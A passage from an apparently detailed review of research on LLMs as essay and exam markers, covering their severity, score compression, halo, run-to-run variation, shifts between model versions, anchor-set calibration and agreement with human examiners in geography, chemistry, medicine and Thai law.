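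Correlation ignores severity, and the audit's contribution is to show how large severity can be. QWK does react to it, but a low QWK does not reveal whether a judge is too harsh, too lenient or simply ranks the essays differently. (Sunkavalli calculated QWK for each competency and averaged the results, so these values are not directly comparable with a QWK for total scores.)

On the English essays, the average scores of the two human ASAP raters differed by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, depending on the task, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient LLM judge was 15% to 33%. The extremes of 11 judges would be expected to differ more than two raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'. This may exaggerate the contrast, because ASAP labels its scores "rater 1" and "rater 2" without identifying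 individuals. If several people scored under each label, their differences in severity would partly cancel out in the averages.

Every judge was more severe than the humans on all four English tasks. LLMs were not more severe in every study, however. The ChatGPT models that Kay and colleagues tested on bioscience essays usually gave higher average marks than the human markers, and *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, reports a model that matched a human expert's overall severity.

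A judge's severity also varies from one task to another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the ENEM essays, but it scored the English essays below the human raters by an average of 19% of the score range. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the judges from lenient to severe on the Portuguese essays, but changed it considerably on the English ones. A correction calculated for one exam may therefore be wrong for another.

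Sunkavalli had also expected severity to distort comparisons between judges. To test this, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the ENEM essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and checked whether the ranking by QWK changed. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, below the 0.107 that random corrections could produce. The test was too weak to detect small effects, so severity may still sometimes put the wrong judge first.

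### Are the judges reluctant to give extreme scores?

Subtracting a constant corrects severity only if a judge is equally severe on weak and strong essays, and the judges of the ENEM essays apparently were not. On average, they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. After correcting for the panel's average severity of about 88 points, their scores would be about 150 points too high for the weakest essays and about 128 too low for the strongest.

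Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, since the highest human scores are partly luck. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, which puts the strongest fifth about 250 points above the average. If 30% of the variance in human scores were rater error, about 75 of those 250 points would be luck, and a judge that always gave the true score would seem about 75 points too severe on these essays. Without a second rater, the real share is unknown. The ENEM figures are therefore an upper limit on compression, the tendency to squeeze scores towards the middle.

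On the English essays, Sunkavalli could avoid the problem by using one rater's scores to sort the essays from weak to strong and the other rater's scores to measure the judges' errors. If the first rater happened to score an essay too high, there is no particular reason to expect the second to do the same, so chance errors in the sorting no longer produce a false gap.

On two of the four tasks, all 11 judges became more severe relative to the human rater as essay quality rose, so the compression there was real. A third task showed no such pattern. On the fourth, which asked for long narratives, most judges exaggerated the differences between weak and strong essays. Anyone planning to use a judge would need to check for compression on their own examination, because it favours the weakest writers at the expense of the strongest.

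Marks for British university essays also show signs of compression. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, analyse the 761 psychology essays from the OPRAISE project in more detail. The standard deviation of each model's marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Some narrowing is expected here as well, because error in human marks widens their spread. If half of the variance in human marks were error, a perfect judge's ratio would be 0.71. A ratio of 0.46 is therefore hard to explain by human error alone, but a ratio of 0.83 need not indicate any compression.

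### Halo

Halo is the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence scores for separate traits. For instance, a rater who likes an essay's argument may also overrate its grammar. Halo is hard to measure because good writers tend to be good at several things, so high correlations between trait scores are weak evidence of it.

A judge can agree closely with human raters on every trait without distinguishing between the traits. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) give an example in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, using 140 English essays, most of them by Asian learners. They built reference scores from the 12 most consistent of 80 raters. When GPT-4.1 scored the complexity of the language, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the reference scores for complexity. When it gave an overall score instead, the correlation with the same complexity scores was 0.93. Human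 raters' overall scores also correlated slightly better with the complexity reference than their complexity scores did (0.76 against 0.74).

To separate halo from real ability, Sunkavalli used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing raters:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log odds that an essay receives score k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ an adjustment for the run, and τₖ the difficulty of reaching score k. A residual is the part of a score that the model doesn't predict. If a judge's residuals for different competencies rise and fall together, some impression of the essay other than its estimated quality is probably affecting all of them.

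On the ENEM essays, the average correlation between residuals was 0.26 for the judges, compared with a human baseline of 0.15 taken from two English tasks. By the pre-registered standard, this narrowly counted as excess halo in the judges. But this compared Portuguese competencies with English traits, so Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English traits as the human raters. This time the median judge had a lower residual correlation than either rater, at 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one task, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other.

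The second comparison is fairer, but it can't show whether the human raters or the LLM judges have more halo, because the statistic depends too heavily on who else is in the analysis. The same human raters had values between 0 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the judges' scores were included. Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and calls the question unresolved.

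Scoring each competency in a separate request, instead of all five at once, reduced the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16 in a test of six of the cheaper judges on 125 essays. Five of the six judges improved.

### What repetition buys

An LLM can give the same essay different scores on different runs. How much it helps to average several scores for each essay depends on how much of the error is random. Researchers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source, and then to predict how reliable the scores would be with more runs, raters or tasks.

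The table below splits the variance for the ENEM essays. The last column is the square root of each variance, which gives the usual size of the effect in points.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | Usual size (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judges' overall severity | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judges' disagreement about particular essays | 14.3% | 59 |
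| Differences between runs of the same judge | 7.8% | 43 |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judges' severity on particular topics | 1.0% | 16 |

Averaging many runs of one judge reduces only the 7.8% part of the variance. Removing it entirely would raise the share due to essays and their topics from about 60% to 65%. That share doesn't measure accuracy, because it reflects what the judges have in common, including any mistakes they share.

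The judges' scores were quite consistent from run to run. Nine judges reached a between-run reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring, and the three Nova models needed two. Much of the remaining randomness came from the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is. Sunkavalli had set it to 0.7. When the temperature was zero, the scores varied less, and one judge's stopped varying at all, but no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points.

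Consistent scores were not necessarily accurate. For each English task, Sunkavalli averaged each judge's three runs and compared its typical error with the typical gap between the two human raters. The best judge's error was slightly smaller than that gap on the long narratives (2.63 points against 2.74), but larger on the other three tasks. On one of these, the error was 3.54 points, nearly twice the raters' gap of 1.88.

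Other studies also find that LLM judges score consistently across runs without applying the same standard. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 165 of the British essays five times and found ICCs of at least 0.97 between runs, yet all three marked too low on average. In Zhao and Li (2026), *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, three models each scored 996 short science answers three times. Their scores were stable across runs and correlated at about 0.90 between models. With the same pass mark, however, the GPT model accepted 69% of the correct answers and the Chinese model Qianwen only 50%.

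Human raters were more reliable than LLM judges in one direct comparison. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two experienced raters and seven models score 120 short texts by 30 learners of Chinese. The models came closest to the human raters on stories based on pictures, and combining human and model scores improved reliability. These estimates are rather uncertain because the study had only two human raters and 30 learners.

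### What a new model version changes

Developers replace their models every few months, and the audit suggests that schools should treat each update as a change of examiner. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, and the average score changed by more than chance would explain in all five. Nova 2 Lite scored the essays 125 points higher than Nova Lite, Llama 4 Maverick about 70 points lower than Llama 3.3, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 20 points lower than Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, but Sonnet 4.6 then scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so the direction of one update does not predict the direction of the next.

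If a school scored its pupils' essays with Sonnet 4.5 one year and Sonnet 4.6 the next, results could appear to fall by 0.74 standard deviations with no change in the pupils' writing. Checking the correlation with human scores would not reveal this shift, since the correlation was slightly higher for Sonnet 4.6 (0.53) than for Sonnet 4.5 (0.51).

QWK changed measurably in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that such shifts would leave it unchanged and so go unnoticed. Between the two Sonnet versions, it fell from 0.36 to 0.25. A drop in QWK can therefore show that something has changed, but not which way the scores have moved or by how much.

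All the judges ran on one commercial platform, so a change in the platform's software could have contributed to these shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using downloadable models whose exact files they had fixed in advance, though their judges scored research proposals rather than essays. The newer version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma's newer version was stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction can fix its scores. The worst change was in Mistral Small, whose new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed between proposals.

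Later models also show large shifts. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had several generations of models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. On 183 papers, the share that Claude Opus 5.5 rated as acceptable was 52 percentage points lower than for Opus 4.6, which was also in Sunkavalli's panel. The two versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57, but the newer one was far stricter. The two Sonnet versions differed in much the same way on the Brazilian essays.

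### Correcting a judge with an anchor set

The severity correction that Kucia and colleagues recommend requires an anchor set, a fixed set of human-scored essays used to measure the judge's average gap from the human scores. Sunkavalli tried this on the ENEM data by drawing anchors at random 200 times and testing the correction on 400 other essays each time. The pre-registered plan did not include these tests.

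Without correction, the typical error averaged 191 points across the judges. It fell to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first ten. Matching the spread of the human scores as well as their average reduced the error to 154 points, although with so few anchors the difference between the two methods could be chance. A more flexible method, which replaced each score with the human score of the same rank, did worse, at 178 points, because it fitted chance patterns in a small sample.

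More anchors can make flexible methods worthwhile. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a linear correction with a neural network that can learn curved relationships. With 100 anchors, the linear correction reproduced the distribution of human scores about twice as well as the network. With 1,500, the network was better on every measure, but few schools have that many marked essays for a single task.

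The effect of calibration is clearest at a pass mark. Sunkavalli set one at 600 points and looked at Nova Lite, a cheap and severe judge. Before correction, 56% of all essays passed on the human score but failed on the judge's (false fails), and 1% did the reverse (false passes). A correction based on 100 anchors cut false fails to 10% but raised false passes to 16%, so 26% of essays were still misclassified.

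Many essays lie close to 600, and a second human rater would also have disagreed with the first about some of them, so the judge's errors don't account for all of that 26%. The English essays give an idea of how often human raters disagree. On one ASAP task with a pass mark of 4 out of 6, the essays that one trained rater passed and the other failed made up only 4% of the total. With an uncorrected judge in place of the second rater, that share ranged from 11% to 86%, with a median of 66%. Sunkavalli doesn't report corrected figures for this task, so it is unknown how close calibration would bring a judge to a human rater there. Based on the ENEM results, Sunkavalli considers none of the judges fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unaided.

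Corsi and colleagues found a similar limit with the British essays. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude Opus 4.6's marks raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and reduced the average error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching the marks to match the human spread then raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6 points, above the original 7.4. If the judge has wrongly placed an essay above average, stretching moves its mark even further from the human one. The higher QWK would mislead a student who cares about the size of the error.

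Showing the judge marked examples beforehand has a similar effect to correcting its scores afterwards. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), examples brought the models' essay marks much closer to the human scale, but the correlation between their rankings and the human ranking stayed near zero.

Anchors can also be used to detect a new version's shift before it affects anyone's marks. Sunkavalli estimates that scoring the same 20 anchors with the old and new versions would reveal each of the four larger shifts in the audit at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions would take about 100 anchors. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 requests that also tests whether the new version ranks the anchors differently or gives nearly all of them the same score. They recommend scoring everything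 again or keeping the old version if the ranking changes, and not using the new version at all if nearly all the scores are the same.

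## Short answers and examination papers at school and university

Examination marks usually depend less on writing quality than essay marks do. Someone marking a geography paper, for example, looks for the facts and explanations listed in a mark scheme and takes off few marks for clumsy sentences. If LLM judges do badly on essays mainly because they weigh writing quality differently from humans, they should do better on examination answers.

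Students in Finland take a national matriculation examination after 12 years of schooling. In *Evaluating Open-Ended High-Stakes Examinations with LLMs*, Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra (2026) had GPT-4o mark all 1,016 Finnish-language answers to one geography question from the autumn 2023 examination. Students had to describe three types of rainfall, typically in 100 to 200 words. Each type was worth five points: one for its name, up to three for explaining how it forms and one for where it occurs.

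For each answer, a search program retrieved the five most relevant passages from the textbook and marking guidelines. The researchers gave GPT-4o these passages with the answer so that it would mark from the approved material rather than its general knowledge. GPT-4o marked every answer five times, and the researchers kept the most common mark. For the official grades, teachers marked the answers first, and a team of expert examiners then did a final, anonymous marking.

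GPT-4o's marks correlated at 0.87 with the official grades. On the scale from 0 to 15, 23% of its marks matched the official grade exactly, 53% were within one point and 75% within two. Another 22% were three or four points away, and 3% were further off. Marking each answer once instead of five times lowered the correlation only to 0.85.

These results are less impressive than they appear. Giving every student an 11 would have come within two points of the official grade for 49% of the answers. Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra describe a two-point gap as typical of human markers, but they had only the final grades, so they could not check this for their question. The question was also easy to mark. The official guidelines list 24 keywords, and the variety of keywords in an answer correlated with the official grade at 0.83, almost as strongly as GPT-4o's marks did.

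GPT-4o sometimes graded answers wrongly because of their keywords. In 1.8% of answers, the examiners gave a lower grade than GPT-4o because the student had used the right terms wrongly. In another 1.6%, they gave a higher grade because they saw understanding in an answer that had few keywords.

### Marking in Finnish and in English

Most of GPT-4o's training text is in English, so Jauhiainen and Garagorry Guerra tested whether it would mark better in that language. They took the 254 answers that GPT-4o had marked at least three points away from the official grade, had an LLM translate them into English and checked the translations. GPT-4o then marked them again, with the textbook and guidelines also in English. The share of all answers that it marked within two points of the official grade rose from 75% to 85%.

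Part of this gain comes from re-marking only the 254 answers with large gaps. The other 762 were already within two points and could not get worse, because GPT-4o did not mark them again in English. Large gaps are also partly due to chance, so some would probably have narrowed after any change of wording. The 85% is therefore an upper limit on what GPT-4o would have achieved if it had marked every answer in English. A fairer test would have GPT-4o mark all 1,016 answers in both languages.

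LLM judges can agree fairly closely with human raters in languages other than English, without translation. Kılıç, Cüvitoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive item pretesting study to develop an automated short-answer grading platform*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, score short answers by Turkish students from 0 to 2. Average QWK with an expert's scores was 0.76 for questions on Turkish history and 0.70 for both reading and science.

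### Weak, middling and strong answers

GPT-4o's accuracy in marking the Finnish answers varied with their official grade. Its mark was within two points of the official grade for 98% of the answers graded 0 and 87% of those graded 12, but for only 55% of those graded 6. Of the answers graded 6, it marked 83% too high and none too low.

Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, studied this pattern with two biology questions. High-school students in Israel explained in Hebrew why carbon monoxide from smoking or a shortage of red blood cells makes exercise harder. The marker checks each answer for the ten elements of a full explanation listed in the rubric.

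A biology education expert marked 152 answers to each question as the reference. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues grouped the answers by how many elements the expert had found, from none to ten, and counted the elements on which another marker disagreed with the expert. If the expert finds elements 1 to 5 and a judge finds elements 1 to 4 and element 6, both give the answer 5 out of 10, but they disagree on two elements. This measure is stricter than comparing total scores, because opposite errors do not cancel out.

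The table gives the average number of disagreements for the smoking question, then for the red blood cell question. The examples were answers that showed the model whether a given element was present.

| Marker | Expert found no elements | Expert found five | Expert found all ten | Average over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0; 0 | 0.12; 0.33 | 0.09; 0.09 | 0.20; 0.29 |
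| Small model trained on 669 students' answers | 0.09; 0.17 | 1.12; 1.50 | 0.27; 1.18 | 0.79; 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 0.60; 0.29 | 2.40; 2.22 | 0.18; 0 | 1.40; 1.38 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.80; 0.86 | 3.50; 3.33 | 0.09; 0 | 1.89; 2.01 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 1.10; 0.71 | 2.70; 2.33 | 0.09; 0 | 1.66; 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten examples | 0.80; 5.57 | 1.30; 4.00 | 0.09; 2.18 | 0.91; 3.86 |

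The GPT models agreed with the expert almost perfectly on complete answers, but disagreed on two to four of the ten elements when an answer contained half of the explanation. One reason is that a judge can mark all ten correctly just by recognising that an answer contains all of them or none of them. For an answer in between, it has to work out which elements are present. A marker who knew only that an answer contained five elements, and guessed which, would disagree with the expert on five of the ten on average.

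Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest that marking partly correct answers also requires a finer interpretation of the rubric, which experienced teachers may do better than LLMs, but they did not test this. The answers can't have been very ambiguous, though, because the second expert's marks stayed close to the first's at every level. The two experts had previously marked some answers together, so other teachers might agree less closely.

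Adapting the model to the task helped most with moderately complete answers. For answers with five elements, giving GPT-4o ten examples instead of two reduced its disagreements from about 3.4 to 2.3, averaged over the two questions. The small model, trained on marked answers from an earlier group of students, had only 1.3 disagreements on these answers, but it did worse than the GPT models on complete answers. With the same number of examples, GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o.

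Claude Opus 4.5 was the best of the LLMs on the smoking question and by far the worst on the other. When the expert found none of the ten elements, Claude found 5.6 on average. The researchers used prompts developed for GPT-4o, which may partly explain the poor result. But the two questions are similar and share a rubric, and Claude's performance still differed widely between them, so a successful trial on one question is weak evidence that a judge will do well on the next.

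Gurin Schleifer and colleagues propose that a model could mark the answers it classifies as fully correct or fully incorrect and leave the rest to a teacher. This would save less time in a class where most answers are partly right.

### Text, equations and drawings

Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, tested a similar division of labour on a whole examination at ETH Zurich. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, scans of 296 students' handwritten papers in German, one page at a time with the matching page of the rubric. It marked 13,616 question parts. Teaching assistants had marked the papers as usual, with one assistant responsible for each question.

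The correlation between the model's and the assistants' total marks was about 0.95. It was lower for each of the six problems separately, from about 0.78 to 0.92, because errors on different problems partly cancel out in the total. The model also marked somewhat severely, giving on average 0.08 points too few per part, or almost 4 points over the 46 parts of this 60-point examination.

Agreement varied with the type of answer. Exact agreement is harder when a question has many possible marks, so the last column of the table gives a macro-F1 over those marks, rescaled so that guessing scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

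| Type of answer | Question parts | Exact agreement | Rescaled macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | 1 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Short answer | 6 | 74% | 0.55 |
| Reaction equation | 3 | 66% | 0.50 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | 69% | 0.37 |
| Numerical calculation | 18 | 65% | 0.34 |
| Symbolic expression | 3 | 65% | 0.31 |
| Combination of types | 4 | 36% | 0.13 |
| Drawing | 1 | 56% | 0.13 |
| Graph | 1 | 33% | −0.10 |

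The model did best on text and reaction equations, and did worse than guessing on the graph. But the rows for long explanations, drawings and graphs are each based on a single question, and most students had answered the long-explanation question largely correctly. The figure for multiple choice is low partly because the model sometimes misjudged which box a student had crossed.

Some errors on diagrams greatly reduced a student's mark. In one case the model mistook the arrow of an energy axis for an electron and gave no credit for a correct sketch. Other disagreements were not clearly model errors. One student wrote Ti (titanium) where the right answer was Tl (thallium). The model marked this wrong, but the assistant gave full credit, probably after misreading the handwriting. Assistants also often gave credit for a serious attempt that led to a wrong result, which the written rubric could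 not fully cover. Without a second human marker, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from such cases.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer considered the unfiltered marks unacceptable for an examination, so they tried keeping only the more favourable ones. When they accepted only marks of at least half the available points, the model could mark 47% of the parts. Of these marks, 6% were more than a quarter of a point too low and 25% were too high. When they accepted only full marks, the model could mark 27% of the parts. Almost none of these marks were too low, but 20% were still too high. The filter therefore protects students from losing points unfairly but still lets others gain them unfairly, which matters where examiners set the pass mark after looking at everyone's results, as many German-speaking universities do.

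### Questions that require more reasoning

Teachers often classify questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which runs from remembering facts, through understanding and applying them, to analysis, evaluation and creation. Emirtekin and Özarslan (2026), in *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education*, used a rubric based on this taxonomy for 232 short answers from a university course. They compared the scores of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 with the human raters' consensus.

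Across the models, QWK for total scores ranged from 0.585 to 0.640 and the correlation from 0.660 to 0.668, so the choice of model made little difference. Agreement on individual criteria fell as the cognitive level rose, and was notably low for higher-order skills. ICC between the human raters ranged from 0.667 to 0.800. ICC and QWK are not directly comparable, but the models probably marked less reliably than the humans, even though they were compared with a consensus score, which is easier to match than a single rater's.

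*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a more technical subject. Human markers reached an ICC of 0.949 with each other, and no model matched that. The models agreed with humans most on questions at the lowest of four cognitive levels. A structured rubric improved agreement for every model.

A likely reason is that factual questions have few acceptable answers, while students can evaluate a policy well in many ways that a rubric does not foresee. A question's difficulty for students predicts agreement less reliably. Kılıç and colleagues found higher QWK on easier questions in history (correlation 0.67) and reading (0.55), but not in science (−0.06).

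Changing the model or prompt may not help with a question that is hard to mark. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compares many combinations of model and settings on two computer-science examinations, using the average of the human graders' marks as the reference. It reports that on each examination, one question was the weak point in most runs (30 of 37 on one examination and 27 of 37 on the other).

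### What a few questions can show

When agreement varies this much between questions, results from only a few are a poor guide to agreement on a whole examination. The 24 history questions in the Turkish study had QWKs from 0.38 to 0.99. If Kılıç and colleagues had used only four of them, chosen at random, the average QWK would typically have been about 0.1 away from the average for all 24. The Finnish correlation of 0.87 comes from a single question, although more than a thousand students answered it.

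*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026) used questions from Japan's 2022 National Assessment of Academic Ability, which about 900,000 ninth-grade pupils took. The answers marked in the study came from 11 AI models, not from pupils. Two of the researchers marked each open answer right or wrong, and GPT-4o did the same. Takami and colleagues then compared the percentage of each model's answers that the humans marked correct with the percentage that GPT-4o marked correct.

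Across the 11 models, these percentages had a correlation of 0.90 for ten science questions and 0.60 for ten mathematics questions. For the four Japanese-language questions, the correlation was about zero, and it fell to −0.60 when the two open-weight models were excluded.

The negative correlation depends on just two answers, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4o ranked the models almost backwards. The human raters gave seven of the nine models 25%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received 37.5% because one rater accepted an answer that the other rejected. GPT-4o gave both models 0%. If both raters had rejected those two answers, all nine models would have had the same human score, and the correlation would have been undefined. If GPT-4o had instead accepted one answer from each of the two models, the correlation would have been +0.29. Takami and colleagues warn against relying on the Japanese-language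 result.

### Does marking for content raise agreement?

Fredrick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies and concluded that LLMs tend to mark well-defined, bounded answers more reliably than extended analytical writing. In one of these studies, by Henkel and others (2024), GPT-4 reached a kappa of 0.70 with human markers on short school answers, close to the 0.75 between humans. In another, by Lundgren (2024), its kappa was at most 0.18 on master's essays in political science. But these studies also differ in other ways, including the students' level and the number of possible marks.

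A better test has the same models mark both kinds of work. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) did this with 32,534 answers to mock versions of the GCSE, the British national examinations for 16-year-olds. The answers covered English, mathematics and three sciences. The English tasks included creative writing, marked separately for content and organisation and for technical accuracy. Two qualified examiners marked every answer independently, so the human marks are a sound basis for comparison. The models were current in June 2026. They received the question, the mark scheme and the answer, and nearly all of them marked without reasoning first.

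Like Han and colleagues, Fox and colleagues compared each model with one examiner at a time and averaged the results. The last column of the table gives the highest agreement a perfect judge could reach, which under Uto's model is roughly the square root of the agreement between the examiners.

| Subject | Best model | Between the two examiners | Between model and examiner | Ceiling for a perfect judge |
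|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The models' agreement with examiners was highest in mathematics but no higher in the sciences than in English, so marking for content did not raise agreement in general. The examiners also agreed with each other much more in mathematics than in the other subjects. Relative to the ceiling, the best models did about equally well in English and mathematics, which suggests that the lower agreement in English reflects inconsistent examiners more than poor judging by the models.

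All three authors work for Medly AI, the company that ran the mock examinations, and have a commercial interest in the result. They also picked the best model in each subject after seeing the scores, which makes the models look slightly better than they are. The English result is based on 899 answers to only eight questions, and QWK is hard to compare between a 40-mark writing task and a science question worth a few marks.

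The models also differed in severity on the English essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge in Sunkavalli's audit, was again one of the two harshest, while GPT-5.5 was among the most neutral.

Agreement seems to depend more on how much the mark scheme leaves to interpretation than on whether it rewards content or style. The sustainability answers earned marks for content, but QWK was only about 0.6, no better than the best result on the American school essays in ASAP 2.0. Human markers also disagree about content when an answer is open-ended. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Laming in which the marks that pairs of markers gave to university examination answers correlated at only 0.47 to 0.72. But a precise rubric does not guarantee that a model will judge well. The two biology experts disagreed on fewer than one element in thirty, while GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on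 about one in seven, even with ten examples per element.

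## Written examinations in medical and legal training

Mark schemes in professional training are often written for examiners who already practise the profession. A rubric may leave the examiner to decide what counts as a "satisfactory" treatment plan or "good" legal reasoning. An LLM judge has to make the same decision without having treated a patient or argued a case.

### A postgraduate course on mechanical ventilation

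Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation*, used ChatGPT to grade 557 answers that a human expert had already marked. The answers came from 215 students on a University of Sydney online course about the machines that help critically ill patients breathe, and the questions followed realistic cases. The researchers gave ChatGPT the questions, the answers and the rubric written for human markers, ran it in five separate sessions and averaged its marks. They call the model GPT-4o, but the technical name they report belongs to the slightly older GPT-4 Turbo.

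Differences between answers accounted for 71% of the variance in the model's marks, and differences in overall severity between sessions for almost none. The remaining 29% arose mainly because the same answer received different marks in different sessions. This session-to-session variation had a variance of 1.67, so a single mark typically moved by about 1.3 points on the 10-point scale, even at a temperature of zero. Averaging five sessions reduces that variance to 0.33. Since the variance between answers was 4.11, the averaged marks have a reliability of 4.11 / (4.11 + 0.33), or 0.93. Random variation therefore explains little of the gap between the averaged marks and the expert's.

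A Bland–Altman analysis describes that gap by plotting the difference between the two marks for each answer against their average. The limits of agreement lie 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean difference and should enclose about 95% of the answers. Here the mean difference was −1.34 points and the standard deviation of the differences was 1.97, so the limits ran from 5.2 points below the expert's mark to 2.5 above it. The two marks differed by more than one point, the most that Jade and Yartsev would accept in a high-stakes examination, on more than 60% of the answers.

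The model's severity explained only part of its disagreement with human markers. The ICC for individual marks was 0.086 in its strictest version and only 0.27 in the consistency version, which ignores severity. Cohen's kappa was −0.08, but this adds little information because kappa counts only exact matches, and an average of five marks will often be a fraction that no human marker would award.

The expert's marks also seem to have varied much less than the model's. Jade and Yartsev do not report the two spreads side by side, but one can work them out, because the consistency ICC links the variance of the differences to the sum of the two variances:

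σ₁² + σ₂² = 1.97² / (1 − 0.269) ≈ 5.3

The variance of the model's averaged marks makes up about 4.4 of this, which leaves 0.9 for the expert's. The standard deviations were therefore about 2.1 points for the model and 0.9 for the expert, and the correlation between the two sets of marks was about 0.36. Because the expert's marks were so close together, even a good judge would probably not have reached a high ICC.

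Agreement was poor for every kind of rubric. The average ICC (absolute agreement) was 0.20 for checklist items, 0.08 for items with a prescribed description of each mark, and about 0.05 for items that required the marker to analyse or evaluate an argument. Jade and Yartsev suggest that the model lacked specialist knowledge and that experts give credit for sound reasoning behind an incomplete answer. That may explain the results for the evaluative items, but it is less convincing for the checklists, one of which simply gave a mark for each of four ways of supporting a patient's breathing. Perhaps nearly all students earned the same checklist marks, or the expert was more generous than the rubric allowed. Each answer had only one human mark, so we can't tell whether the model marked too harshly or the expert too generously.

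Agreement may also have depended on the model. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, tested several models on 902 answers to 12 questions about liver and digestive diseases from examinations at Sorbonne University in Paris. Three doctors independently gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and QWK between pairs of doctors was 0.90 to 0.92. QWK with the doctors' majority grade was 0.88 and 0.90 in two runs for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.77 and 0.79 for GPT-5, and 0.29 and 0.31 for GPT-4o.

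Models can therefore agree closely with human raters on medical answers, but GPT-4o can do badly even where doctors agree with one another. GPT-4o did far better on the Finnish geography answers, so a weak model is not the whole explanation. Sidali and colleagues put many answers into one prompt, which may have hurt some models more than others. They also found that four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were among the hardest for the two best models.

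### Three examiners and 26 judges on Thai law

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when examiners disagree. They gave five candidates a mock version of the Thai bar examination, which lawyers must pass to practise, with three essay questions on company and partnership law. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 LLMs each scored all 15 answers, using the same material: the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

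Under the regulation, the score depends on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable", 5 or 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". In three answers to one question, the candidate correctly concluded that a supplier could demand payment from a company, but did not cite the section of the law that is decisive in the model answer. The regulation does not specify how serious such an omission is. The table shows the scores from the three examiners and from the three judges that the researchers studied most closely.

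| Contested answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Examiners' average | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three examiners thought the conclusions were correct. Examiner A considered the reasoning unusable without the missing section, while B and C thought it was good enough for a high or fairly high score.

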